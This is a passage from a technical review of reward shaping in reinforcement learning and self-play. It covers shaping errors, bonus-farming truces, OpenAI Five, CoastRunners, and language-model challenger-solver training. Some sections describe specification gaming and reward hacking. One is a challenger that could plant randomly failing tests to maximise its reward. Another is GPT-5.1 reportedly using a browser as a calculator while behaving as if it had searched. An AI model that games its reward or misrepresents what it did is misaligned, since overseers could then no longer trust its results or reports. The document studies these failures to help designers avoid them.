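| Potential that favours matching | matching 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | the safe option, and matching 0% of the time |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | mismatching |

With a misleading potential, the players still ended at an equilibrium of the original game, although a worse one. They settled after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 for players without shaping. The bonus in the last row added 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for a mismatch. Mismatching then gave a total reward of 30, compared with 20 for matching, so it became an equilibrium of the new game.

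The choice of equilibrium matters less in a two-player zero-sum game because, as Lu and colleagues note, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. A shaped self-play agent that reaches any of them is as safe against a perfect opponent as an unshaped one, though it may be better or worse at exploiting a weak opponent's mistakes. The greater danger is that training stops before reaching an equilibrium, which the theorem does not rule out.

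### Being paid for the lead when play stops

The guarantee for games that end depends on giving every final state a potential of 0. If the last state has a nonzero potential, the agent also receives γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ), which depends partly on its own moves.

Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first goal and 1,000γ for entering the second, where γ is the discount factor. It therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1, which is true of practically every discount factor in use.

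This mistake can reward an agent for protecting a lead instead of trying to win. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for a player who is ahead or has won and −0.5 for one who is behind or has lost. On the last turn, the leader can hold its position for a draw or try an attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses. If the outcome reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the attack is worth 0.2 and the draw 0. If the final states keep their potentials and there is no discounting, the draw is worth 0.5 and the attack only 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the agent should take the draw. These figures leave out the −0.5 for the current state, which both options share. Setting the final potentials to 0 restores the gap of 0.2 in favour of attacking.

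Grześ's rule applies wherever a training game stops, including at a time limit. A position where one game stops keeps its usual potential in games that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. This fails because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end, and the potentials of those states can differ as much as those of the goals did. Without discounting, a non-zero final potential leaves the best play unchanged if all final states share it. Klassen's chain has only one goal, so the goal's potential of 9 did not change the best play.

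An exception applies when a training run cuts a game off partway and adds the algorithm's own estimate of the value of the rest. In a shaped game, that estimate is already lower by the potential of the state where the game was cut off. The potential should keep its usual value there, because setting it to 0 would subtract it twice.

The rule also applies to equilibria. Grześ ends Devlin and Kudenko's cooperative game after two moves and gives the mismatch state a large potential that it keeps when the game ends. Mismatching becomes a new equilibrium, even though the shaping reward is potential-based at every step.

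With a correct final potential, the winning move earns 1 − Φ(*s*), so if the potential just before the win is 5, that move gets a reward of −4 in training. Winning is still the best policy, because every other ending also subtracts the 5, and delaying the end loses as much reward in the long run. But an agent that has seen few endings may at first learn to avoid them all. Müller and Kudenko calculate that when reaching the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0, the potentials must span a range of less than 1 for the immediate rewards to favor the right moves from the start.

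### Leaving out the discount factor

If the agent trains with γ below 1, the shaping reward should be γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). The plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*) at every step, which is 0.5 when γ = 0.95 and Φ(*s′*) = 10.

The excess is easy to miss because the plain difference gives an agent 0 for staying put, while the correct formula gives it −0.5 per step. Without that penalty, an agent can move to a state with a high potential, collect the reward for getting there and never lose it. The following table compares the options of a player who is one move from a win worth 1, in a state with a potential of 10. The final potential is 0.

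| Reward | Win now | Stay put forever |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 |
| With correct shaping | −9 | −10 |
| With γ left out of the shaping | −9 | 0 |

Correct shaping lowers the value of both options by 10, so the gap between them stays at 1. Leaving out γ makes staying put better by 9. With γ left out, any potential above 1 in this position would make the agent stop short of winning.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, made this substitution knowingly. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory, using γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.95 in most of the learning algorithms. They judged the practical effect negligible in their case, because an experiment with matching discount factors and a final potential of 0 also gave reasonable results. They added that learning with deep neural networks isn't guaranteed to be optimal anyway.

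This is weak evidence that the mismatch is safe in general. The matched experiment used a different task, with emergency signals that the other experiments lacked, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. The factory agents also had no separate reward for success. The designers put everything they wanted, from finished tasks to avoided collisions, into the potential and rewarded the agents only for changes in it. In theory, correct shaping with no other reward gives every policy the same return, so the agents have nothing to maximise. In a game with an outcome reward, the mismatch adds reward that competes with the reward for winning, as it does in the table.

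### Newer extensions

Many recent bonuses encourage curiosity, for instance by rewarding an agent for reaching states it cannot yet predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a screen of random images, which never become predictable. These bonuses depend on everything the agent has seen during training, not just a single step, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, including the agent's whole history, and gave methods for converting a bonus into this form. Their proof requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. In two small test environments, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and some also sped up training.

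Müller and Kudenko study how to make a valid potential more useful. With positive potentials and γ below 1, a small step forward can earn a negative shaping reward. For example, at γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, the potential must rise by more than about 0.1 for the shaping reward to be positive. They propose adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changes the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Because the constant disappears on the last step, a large shift can make the agent seek out any ending or avoid all endings early in training, so the method suits long tasks better than short ones.

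Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, replace the original reward with one that a neural network learns. Their theorem requires only that the new reward rank all possible courses of play in the same order as the original. In a game without chance events, this leaves each player's best responses and the Nash equilibria unchanged.

This result doesn't hold when outcomes depend on chance, because the best move then depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Replacing the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss with 1, 0.9 and −1 keeps the order. But the attack that wins six times in ten is still worth 0.2 on average, while a draw is now worth 0.9, so the draw becomes the better choice. The proof also assumes that the other players' moves are predictable once their policies are fixed, so it doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

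In practice, the network only approximates the right order. Abboud and Gal tested the method on groups of 8 to 32 agents navigating a grid, where rewards arrived only every 20 steps. Their agents generally collected more of the original reward than agents with a distance-based potential or no shaping, most clearly in the larger groups. But with too little exploration, some agents moved back and forth to collect a small reward on every other step. The original reward already allowed this because it paid 0.01 for each waypoint reached. A replacement that ranks behaviour exactly as the original does will keep such a flaw, and so will potential-based shaping.

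## What changes when both players learn from the same bonus?

In the earlier examples, only one player earned a bonus for harmless attacks. In self-play, both players normally have the same reward function, so the opponent earns the bonus too. Delaying a win is risky in a zero-sum game because the losing player uses every extra turn to escape or hit back. A bonus on every turn removes this safeguard by giving the losing player a reason to let the delay continue.

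Suppose the player one attack away from winning earns a bonus of 0.02 per attack, with γ = 0.99, and the opponent earns the same bonus for its own harmless attacks. If the player wins at once, it gets 1.02 and the opponent gets −1. If the two trade harmless attacks forever, each gets 2.00. The player in front gains 0.98 by not winning, and its opponent gains 3, so neither has an incentive to finish the game. Their returns now add up to 4, so the game is no longer zero-sum but general-sum. Lu and colleagues note that a general-sum game may have several equilibria with different payoffs.

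### When a truce holds

Now suppose both players are one attack away from winning. Farming is then a gamble on the opponent's restraint. If the opponent wins with probability *q* after each harmless attack, farming forever returns

(*b* − *q*)/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

With *b* = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, continuing to trade attacks beats winning at once only if *q* is below about 0.5%, or one turn in 205. Trading attacks forever is an equilibrium, but so is winning at the first chance, because a player whose opponent is about to win should win first.

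The truce is therefore fragile between two players who know how to finish. Beginners, however, seldom win, so *q* starts near zero, and they can discover the bonus for attacking long before they can finish a game. If they settle into farming, they get little practice at finishing, and the threat that would break the truce never develops. This is more likely when one network plays both sides, because an update that makes one player farm more does the same to the other.

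### A fighting game that pays for brawling

*FightLadder*, the fighting-game benchmark whose baseline algorithms could not learn well from wins and losses alone, adds a reward for damage. In *Street Fighter II* and two of its other games, a fighter's reward at each step is

α(3 × damage dealt − damage taken),

where α is a scaling factor. The end of a round brings a further bonus for the winner and a penalty for the loser. If each fighter loses 10 points of health, each receives 3 × 10 − 10 = +20 before scaling. An exchange pays whenever a fighter deals more than a third of the damage it takes. In the benchmark's other two games, damage dealt has a weight of 1, so an even exchange pays nothing. The designers chose the weights for practical performance, and they describe the weighting as a way to control how aggressive the agents are.

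The fighters cannot keep hitting each other forever because their health runs out, so the reward is more likely to change how they fight than to stop them from finishing the round. Suppose each starts with 100 points of health. A fighter that deals 20 damage, takes 10 and wins when the clock runs out earns 50 from the damage terms, while one that deals 95 and takes 100 loses the round but earns 185. The bonus for winning could outweigh this difference, but the benchmark trains with γ = 0.94, so a bonus 100 steps away is discounted to 0.2% of its value.

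*FightLadder* justifies the reward by arguing that the better of two policies always earns more than the other on average. That holds in the brawl, where the winner earns 205 and the loser 185. But each agent maximises its own reward rather than its lead over the opponent, and the loser of a brawl still earns more than an agent that wins when time runs out.

### Subtracting the opponent's reward

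The usual fix is to subtract the opponent's reward from the agent's own. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) subtracts the average of the enemies' rewards in games between teams of five. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same idea for one-on-one fights in a similar battle game.

When two players trade harmless attacks, each now earns 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so winning is again the better choice. For fighters who deal damage *D* and take damage *T*, the damage terms become

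(3*D* − *T*) − (3*T* − *D*) = 4(*D* − *T*).

An even exchange gives a reward of 0, the narrow win by timeout gives 40, and the lost brawl gives -20. The weight of 3 now only scales the damage reward, so raising it no longer makes the fighters more aggressive.

Subtracting the opponent's bonus from each player's own does not remove the incentive to stall when only the stronger side can collect the bonus. Suppose the leader has pinned its opponent so that it cannot attack. After subtraction, the leader gets 0.02 per turn and the pinned player gets −0.02. The game is zero-sum again, but collecting the bonus forever is still worth 2.00 to the leader, while winning at once is worth only 1.02. The pinned player would now do better to lose quickly and receive −1.02 than to keep playing and receive −2.00.

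If the designer subtracts the opponent's whole reward, including the loser's −1, the bonus above which one-sided farming is worth more than winning doubles from about 0.0101 to about 0.0202. With a bonus of 0.02, a win is worth 2.02, slightly more than farming. With a bonus of 0.03, farming is worth 3.00 and winning 2.03. Subtraction also makes blocking a harmless attack as valuable as making one, so the agents may put effort into blocking attacks that don't matter.

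### Why self-play hides the fault

An agent that plays an identical copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it has learned to farm the bonus or to play perfectly. Ratings against past copies are more informative, but they still compare agents trained on the same reward.

The fault also affects the agents' training data, because each agent trains on the positions that its opponent's play produces. An opponent that only farms never seriously attacks, so the agent gets no practice at defending and no evidence that delay is dangerous. Its estimate that farming is worthwhile is correct against that opponent but wrong against one that plays to win.

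In *FightLadder*'s main test, the highest-rated agent on the left side of the screen came from league training, which includes opponents that specialise in beating the main agent. Its Elo rating was 1682, compared with 1395 for the game's built-in opponent. Yet new agents trained to exploit it won about 94% of the time. Across the five multi-agent training methods, such exploiters won between 88% and 100% of the time. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by guarding and using well-timed low kicks. An agent with a high rating can therefore still have serious weaknesses. It is unclear whether the damage reward caused them, because *FightLadder* did not repeat the test with a zero-sum reward.

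*MiniHedgemony*, a student project by Wang and Soatto, trained an attacker and a defender in a 20-turn wargame about allocating limited resources. With rewards that followed the game's own scoring, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. When Wang and Soatto added a heavier penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for acting, both sides often became passive, and more games ran out of time. In several of these runs, the two sides learned to preserve their scores together instead of competing. Elo comparisons between generations stopped being meaningful, but the problem was visible in the timeout rate. This small study does not establish whether passivity was the best policy under the new rewards or whether the agents had simply failed to learn.

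The designer can check for a truce directly by adding up both players' training returns. In a zero-sum game the outcome rewards sum to 0, so a rising total means that the players have found a way to gain together from the bonus. If each player's bonus is also subtracted from the opponent's reward, the total is always 0, and the designer has to look at game lengths and results against outside opponents instead. Those opponents should train on the outcome reward alone, since an opponent that also earns the bonus might join the truce.

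### Choosing between equilibria on purpose

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use altered rewards to reach a better equilibrium of the original game. Their basic example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | −10 |
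| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

The table gives the payoff to the hunter choosing the row. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 4 each, and so is both hunting hare, with a payoff of 1 each.

Hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 11/12. If both hunters start below that level, training moves both towards hunting hare. When each starting probability is random, both fall below 11/12 about 84% of the time, so ordinary training finds the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag, at most 16% of the time. If the penalty for hunting stag alone is 100 instead of 10, that maximum falls to 2%.

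Tang and colleagues' remedy is to train pairs of hunters on many randomly altered payoff tables, some of which make hunting the stag much easier to learn. For example, if the payoff for hunting it alone were 0 instead of −10, a hunter would need its partner to join in only half the time for the stag to be worth hunting. The method then scores every trained pair on the original payoffs, keeps the best and, if necessary, trains it further on those payoffs. Tang and colleagues prove that when the altered payoffs are drawn evenly between −1 and 1, *N* attempts find the better equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is above 99% for ten attempts.

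In larger games, they randomised the weights on events that already earn reward. They tested this on two grid games and on Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating one another. Standard training failed to find the risky cooperative strategies, even with added exploration methods. Training on randomised rewards, however, found strategies with higher payoffs for every player.

It matters that training on the true payoffs comes last. Hunters that have learned to hunt stag together have no reason to stop when the true payoffs return. If a pair has learned something from the altered payoffs that is not an equilibrium of the original game, training on the true payoffs gives at least one player a reason to change, a correction that is missing when the bonus is permanent. A two-player zero-sum game has no better-paying equilibrium to find, but altered rewards could still help its players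 practise a skill they would otherwise avoid, such as lunging in the fencing game.

### When one player sets the other's tasks

Language models often train in a different form of self-play, in which one copy of a model (the challenger) sets tasks and another (the solver) attempts them. Their interests partly conflict, but *J-Zero* (2026) describes one such system and notes that the game is not strictly zero-sum, because the challenger's tasks must also be varied and valid.

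Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. The solver gets +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. The challenger's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, typically out of eight:

- −1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks
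- −0.8 if the solver always fails or always succeeds
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

Between the extremes, the solver's average reward is 2*s* − 1, so the two rewards add up to 0.2*s* and the game is nearly zero-sum. Both players lose reward on a bug that nobody can fix, so the challenger does best with bugs that are hard but not so hard that all eight attempts are likely to fail. Wei and colleagues put the best success rate for a single attempt at around 0.2, but calculating it from the formula gives about 0.26.

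This reward does not depend on whether the solver learns anything, so Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough challenger could earn the maximum while teaching the solver nothing. It could write a test that passes at random, with the probability that maximizes its reward, whatever the solver does. If the rules required repeatable results, the test could instead use a random-looking number computed from the text of the solver's code. If the tests were fixed, the challenger could hide a randomly failing routine in the software and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver could not find it. Wei and colleagues call these strategies dominant but concede that the term is not strictly correct, because the solver could still make its own results worse.

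Even a challenger with fewer options could concentrate on one kind of difficulty and keep its reward without ever introducing a new skill. In their example, it sets multiplication problems and makes the numbers longer as the solver improves. It could also chain tasks together. A solver that gets each task right 80% of the time completes a chain of six about 26% of the time. Once it gets each task right 90% of the time, a chain of thirteen brings the completion rate back to about 25%.

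Wei and colleagues propose three precautions:

- base the tasks on large and varied collections of real data
- keep the challenger close to its initial instructions, so that it does not search too far for the best strategy
- avoid using self-play to improve natural language without continued contact with human language.

Their argument is theoretical, and their own training improved the solver's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. However, replacing the challenger's reward with one that ignored the solver's results made almost no difference. They suspect the solver's success rate was too noisy a signal to learn from. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about a challenger that can optimise a reward based on that rate well.

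### What happened in later experiments

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) reports a failure similar to the random test. The challenger wrote Python programs, and the solver predicted their output. Without a filter on the programs, accuracy fell from about 14% to below 1% under all four reward combinations tested. Even when the solver's reward came from checking its answers against real outputs, training failed because the challenger produced programs whose output varied with random settings or side effects. When the solver instead earned reward for agreeing with its own other answers, that reward approached its maximum as accuracy collapsed.

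A filter admitting only programs that gave the same output when run twice kept training stable, with accuracy between 67% and 71%. When even 5% of the faulty programs were admitted after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy later fell. But the filter cannot exclude every useless task. A program could scramble its input and use the result to choose one of four letters to print, so the same input always gives the same letter. A solver that couldn't follow the scrambling would guess correctly a quarter of the time, which is almost the ideal rate under Wei and colleagues' reward.

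In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that a challenger, which wrote practice theorems to help a solver, became less useful over a long run. The solver's task was to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. When the challenger's reward was based only on the solver's success rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver received more provable practice theorems, but they did not help it prove more targets.

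Bailey and colleagues added another copy of the model to score each practice theorem for clarity and relevance. This raised the projected long-run share of targets solved from 65.5% to 67.1%. The 1.6-point gain is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. A challenger that never trained did worse than the one that wrote convoluted theorems, so preventing the challenger from learning can do more harm than letting it write convoluted theorems. A challenger that never saw the unsolved targets did no better than training without a challenger, which supports the advice to base tasks on real problems.

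Rewarding variety may not be enough to prevent such narrowing. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that a challenger's questions can look varied while exercising the same few underlying patterns. In *SCOPE* (2026), the challenger was supposed to base its tasks on source documents, but without a separate judge to filter its output, it drifted to generic tasks unrelated to those documents.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward the challenger for what a task would teach the solver. The challenger gets more reward when training on its task would change the solver in the same direction as training on a reference problem. In the theorem-proving experiment, the challenger could see the reference theorem and learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.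 In a coding experiment, where the challenger could not see the reference problems, the method beat a reward for difficulty by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that such exploitation was infrequent and diminished with stronger base models. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Self-play with Tool-R0's weaker models often stopped improving within a few rounds, whereas Bailey and colleagues' challenger began to deteriorate markedly only after about four million generated answers. All these systems also need a way to judge the solver's answers. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists keeping tasks varied and suitably difficult as unsolved problems in areas where no program can check the answers, because the challenger then has no reliable success rate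 to aim for.

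## What have game-playing agents done when paid for more than winning?

Several of the best-described game agents with added rewards date from 2016 to 2019. Training methods have improved since then, but the designers published the size of each reward, so readers can compare an agent's reward for winning with its rewards for everything else.

### Wrestlers that stood still

In 2017, Bansal and colleagues gave their simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty-takers 1,000 points for a win and took away 1,000 for a loss. Beginners that could not yet walk almost never won, so the agents also got an "exploration reward" at every step for basic movement, which faded out during training. If *s*ₜ is the exploration reward at step *t*, *R* the reward for the result and *T* the last step of the game, the agent received

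*r*ₜ = αₜ*s*ₜ + (1 − αₜ) × [*t* = *T*] × *R*

where [*t* = *T*] is 1 on the last step and 0 on every other. The weight α fell steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 for penalty shoot-outs. In a typical run, this phase took up only 10–15% of the training. After that, only the result counted.

To test the effect of fading out the exploration reward, Bansal and colleagues trained a second set of agents that kept the full exploration reward throughout, as well as the reward for the result. They matched the two sets against each other at intervals during training and averaged the results over 800 games each time. The agents with the fading reward won by a clear margin at sumo, and they also won the penalty shoot-outs, both as kicker and as defender.

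The losing agents' habits matched particular terms in their reward:

- Wrestlers earned points for staying upright and lost points for being far from the centre of the ring. They learned to stand and move to the centre, and little else.
- The defender earned points for staying upright in front of the goal. It learned to stay upright but not to defend.
- The kicker lost points for its distance from the ball and for the ball's distance from the goal. It carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, so it never had to let the ball get away. A defender trained with the fading reward beat it easily.

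A humanoid wrestler received 5 points per step for staying upright, and training used a discount factor of γ = 0.995. By a rough calculation, standing in the centre forever was therefore worth 5/0.005 = 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win.

Suppose 500 steps remain, and ignore the small penalties for effort. An agent that stands until time runs out gets about 918 points for standing and loses about 82 to the discounted penalty for a draw, for a total of roughly 840. An attack that settles the bout at once returns 1,000 if it works and −1,000 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if it works more than 92% of the time. If only the result counted, standing would return about −82, and the attack would be worth trying if it worked more than 46% of the time.

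The 800-game comparisons measured win rates rather than returns, so they do not show that standing still was the best policy under the permanent reward. But the calculation suggests that a wrestler had a reason to attack only if it was almost sure of winning. If its opponent also stood still, it had no other reason to fight.

The exploration reward was still necessary at the start, because agents without it could not learn the games. Some of the skills it taught lasted after it was removed. In a separate test with simulated wind, a sumo wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a maximum of 500, while an agent trained only to walk lasted 179. Standing helps a wrestler win, so the reward for winning was enough to maintain the skill. The agents also learned to duck, block and feint, although the exploration reward had no term for these moves.

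The reward that remained after the fading still depended on more than the result. A successful defender got 500 extra points for having touched the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found that this made its play look more realistic. The defender could not collect these bonuses without a successful defence, but they could still change its choices. Leaving aside the bonus for standing, a certain save without touching the ball gives 1,000 points. Going for the ball gives 1,500 if it works and −1,000 if it fails, so the defender should go for it whenever that works more than 80% of the time.

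### The reward table of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, received shaping rewards throughout its training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the system. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building, and the heroes collect gold and experience to grow stronger. A game takes about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 time steps, so a reward for winning alone would arrive very late. The designers chose the shaping rewards at the start from their knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. The table gives some of these rewards.

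| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero concerned |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | the hero concerned |
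| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | the hero concerned |

Destroying a single barracks earned more reward than winning the game. A hero that kept all its individual rewards could also earn more than the win reward by collecting over 833 gold. During training, the designers made the heroes share their individual rewards more and more equally, until each received a fifth of the total. The team then had to collect about 4,200 gold for each hero's share to match the reward for a win.

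The designers penalized killing an enemy because the killer also gains a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward. They also made health worth more to a hero close to death. Going from zero to 10% of full health was worth 0.44, compared with 0.10 for going from 90% to 100%.

A hero kept its reward for gold even after spending or losing it. If the reward had depended on how much gold the hero held, every purchase would have reduced it, and an agent early in training might have learned to hoard. But a reward for all the gold ever collected is not subtracted at the end of the game, as a potential-based reward would be. The designers write that they modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply. In principle, a team could have kept earning reward by collecting gold from the weak computer-controlled units that appear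 throughout the game, instead of finishing it.

Subtracting the enemies' average reward made this less attractive, though a team far ahead could still profit from it.

The designers also reduced every reward except the one for the result as the game went on. They multiplied a reward earned *T* minutes into the game by

0.6^(*T*/10)

which is 0.6 after ten minutes and about 0.1 after 45. Their aim was to balance the learning. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect far more reward towards the end, so without the correction the agents would have learned mostly from the late stages. The correction also made farming less profitable late in the game. With equal sharing, matching the reward for a win took about 4,200 gold at the start and about 41,500 after 45 minutes.

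It is hard to say how far the rewards distorted OpenAI Five's play. Early in training, it tended to fight in large groups rather than collect resources, which won some games quickly but left it no way to recover if it fell behind. It later played more like humans. The designers think the shaped reward probably influenced its style, but they had no rigorous way to analyse the effect. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, so a reward without any guarantee can produce superhuman play, although a different reward might have worked better.

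In a small experiment, the designers also trained an agent on the game's result alone. It learned much more slowly than the shaped agent, but it consistently beat a scripted opponent. It seemed weaker than the shaped agent early in a game and learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. The discount horizon was about an hour in the outcome-only run and three minutes in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping.

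### Fighting styles made to order

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to play in a particular way as well as to win. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for three-minute duels in the commercial game Blade & Soul. Every agent received a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus the change in its health lead, with each fighter's health scaled from 0 to 10. To create three styles, they added a time penalty, changed the relative weight of the two fighters' health in the reward, and added a penalty for distance from the opponent.

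| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per step of 0.1 seconds | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Weight of the distance charge | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a duel | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Win rate against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

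The agents learned the intended styles. Although the penalties were small, the aggressive agent's duels were just over a third as long as the defensive agent's. Training used a discount factor of 0.995, so the aggressive agent's total time penalty could never exceed 1.6, compared with 10 for the result, and it could not have gained by losing quickly to avoid the penalty. Oh and colleagues changed more than one weight between styles, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

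The defensive agent's duels lasted almost exactly 180 seconds, the time limit, so nearly all of them must have run out of time. The agent still beat the baseline in 63% of their games. The designers had asked for a defensive style, but in another project a designer would call this stalling and look for the fault in the reward.

The baseline agent trained against its own past copies and was rewarded only for winning and health. The three styled agents beat it, but they had also trained against a shared pool of opponents from all three styles, so the variety of opponents could explain their success rather than the added rewards.

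In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues kept the style rewards and compared a shared pool of opponents with a separate pool for each style. Against unfamiliar opponents of the other two styles, the defensive agent won 75.3% of its games after training with the shared pool and 56.5% after training only against its own style. The aggressive agent won about 65% either way. Oh and colleagues explain that an opponent has to fight back when attacked, so an aggressive agent has much the same experience whoever it faces.

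The aggressive agent had the lowest win rate against the baseline but by far the best record against professional players. The professionals said they needed breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never gave them. Oh and colleagues had slowed the agents' reactions to about 230 milliseconds, the average for professionals, so faster reflexes are an unlikely explanation. The record covers only twelve games, but it suggests that a bonus for aggression can help an agent against opponents who tire without helping it against those who don't.

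### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners that went in circles hitting green blocks. It was a single agent, trained without self-play on the game's own score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

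The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

This is clearer evidence of specification gaming than the wrestlers provide, because circling actually earned more than finishing. More training on the same score would not have corrected it. The problem was visible only in the boat's path, since the score alone looked like a success.

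Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In the original account, however, the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race, so the designers would have needed to add one before making the target reward potential-based could help.

OpenAI suggested learning from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or adding a small amount of human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues point out that agents can exploit human feedback too. In one of their examples, a simulated hand that was being trained to grasp an object learned to fool the human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera.

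### Language models paid to use tools

Designers of language models face a similar choice when a model can call a tool, such as a web search. A reward for calling the tool is an action bonus, like a reward for attacking. In the recent studies below, a single model answers questions without an opponent, so they do not involve self-play.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a model to answer questions about the positions of objects in photographs and let it zoom in on part of an image before answering. When they rewarded only correct answers, the share of attempts with a zoom fell from around 20% early in training to about 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

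Kim and colleagues then tested rewards for using the tool. One of them, in simplified notation, was

reward = C + λ × C × U

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, U is 1 if the model used the tool at least once, and λ is the size of the bonus. A model cannot farm this bonus with wrong answers or by zooming again and again. But the bonus can still make the tool worth using when it lowers accuracy. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.5 with the tool and 1 without. On a question that the model would get right 90% of the time without the tool, using the tool earns more as long as accuracy stays above 60%.

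Another version rewarded tool use even when the answer was wrong, but the bonus shrank as the model used the tool more often on a given question, and fell to zero once tool use reached a set rate. Beyond that rate, the model has no reason to use the tool more, which limits how much the bonus can distort its behaviour.

Rewarding tool use led the model to call its zoom tool in practically every attempt, but accuracy improved only marginally. Kim and colleagues link this to the model's reasoning becoming more repetitive during training, which happened with or without the bonus. Adding a term that encouraged varied attempts gave the best accuracy, although tool use still declined.

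A model that could never use the tool reached 58.1%, compared with 59.2% for the model that used it early on and then almost stopped. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool helped the model learn something it could later do without it. The tool's role resembles that of the wrestlers' fading reward, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is weak evidence for their conclusion.

Other designers avoid rewarding tool calls themselves. *MUA-RL* (2025) lists common rewards for using the right format, naming the right tool and making calls that run successfully, but replaces them with a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise.

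According to *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), however, rewarding only the final answer has the opposite weakness, because needless tool calls go unpenalized as long as the answer is right. The paper adds a penalty for each call that a second model judges unnecessary, such as a web search for a mathematics problem. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the model isn't given a reason to make more of them. The model could still learn to make needless calls that the second model mistakes for necessary ones.

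*Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for reward hacking by research agents that search for information. These agents can influence which sources are used to calculate their reward, and the paper calls the resulting failures subtle and prevalent.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a related habit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. They call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. One would expect a reward for using the browser to produce this behaviour, since even a simple sum would count as use. But the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which reward in training produced it.

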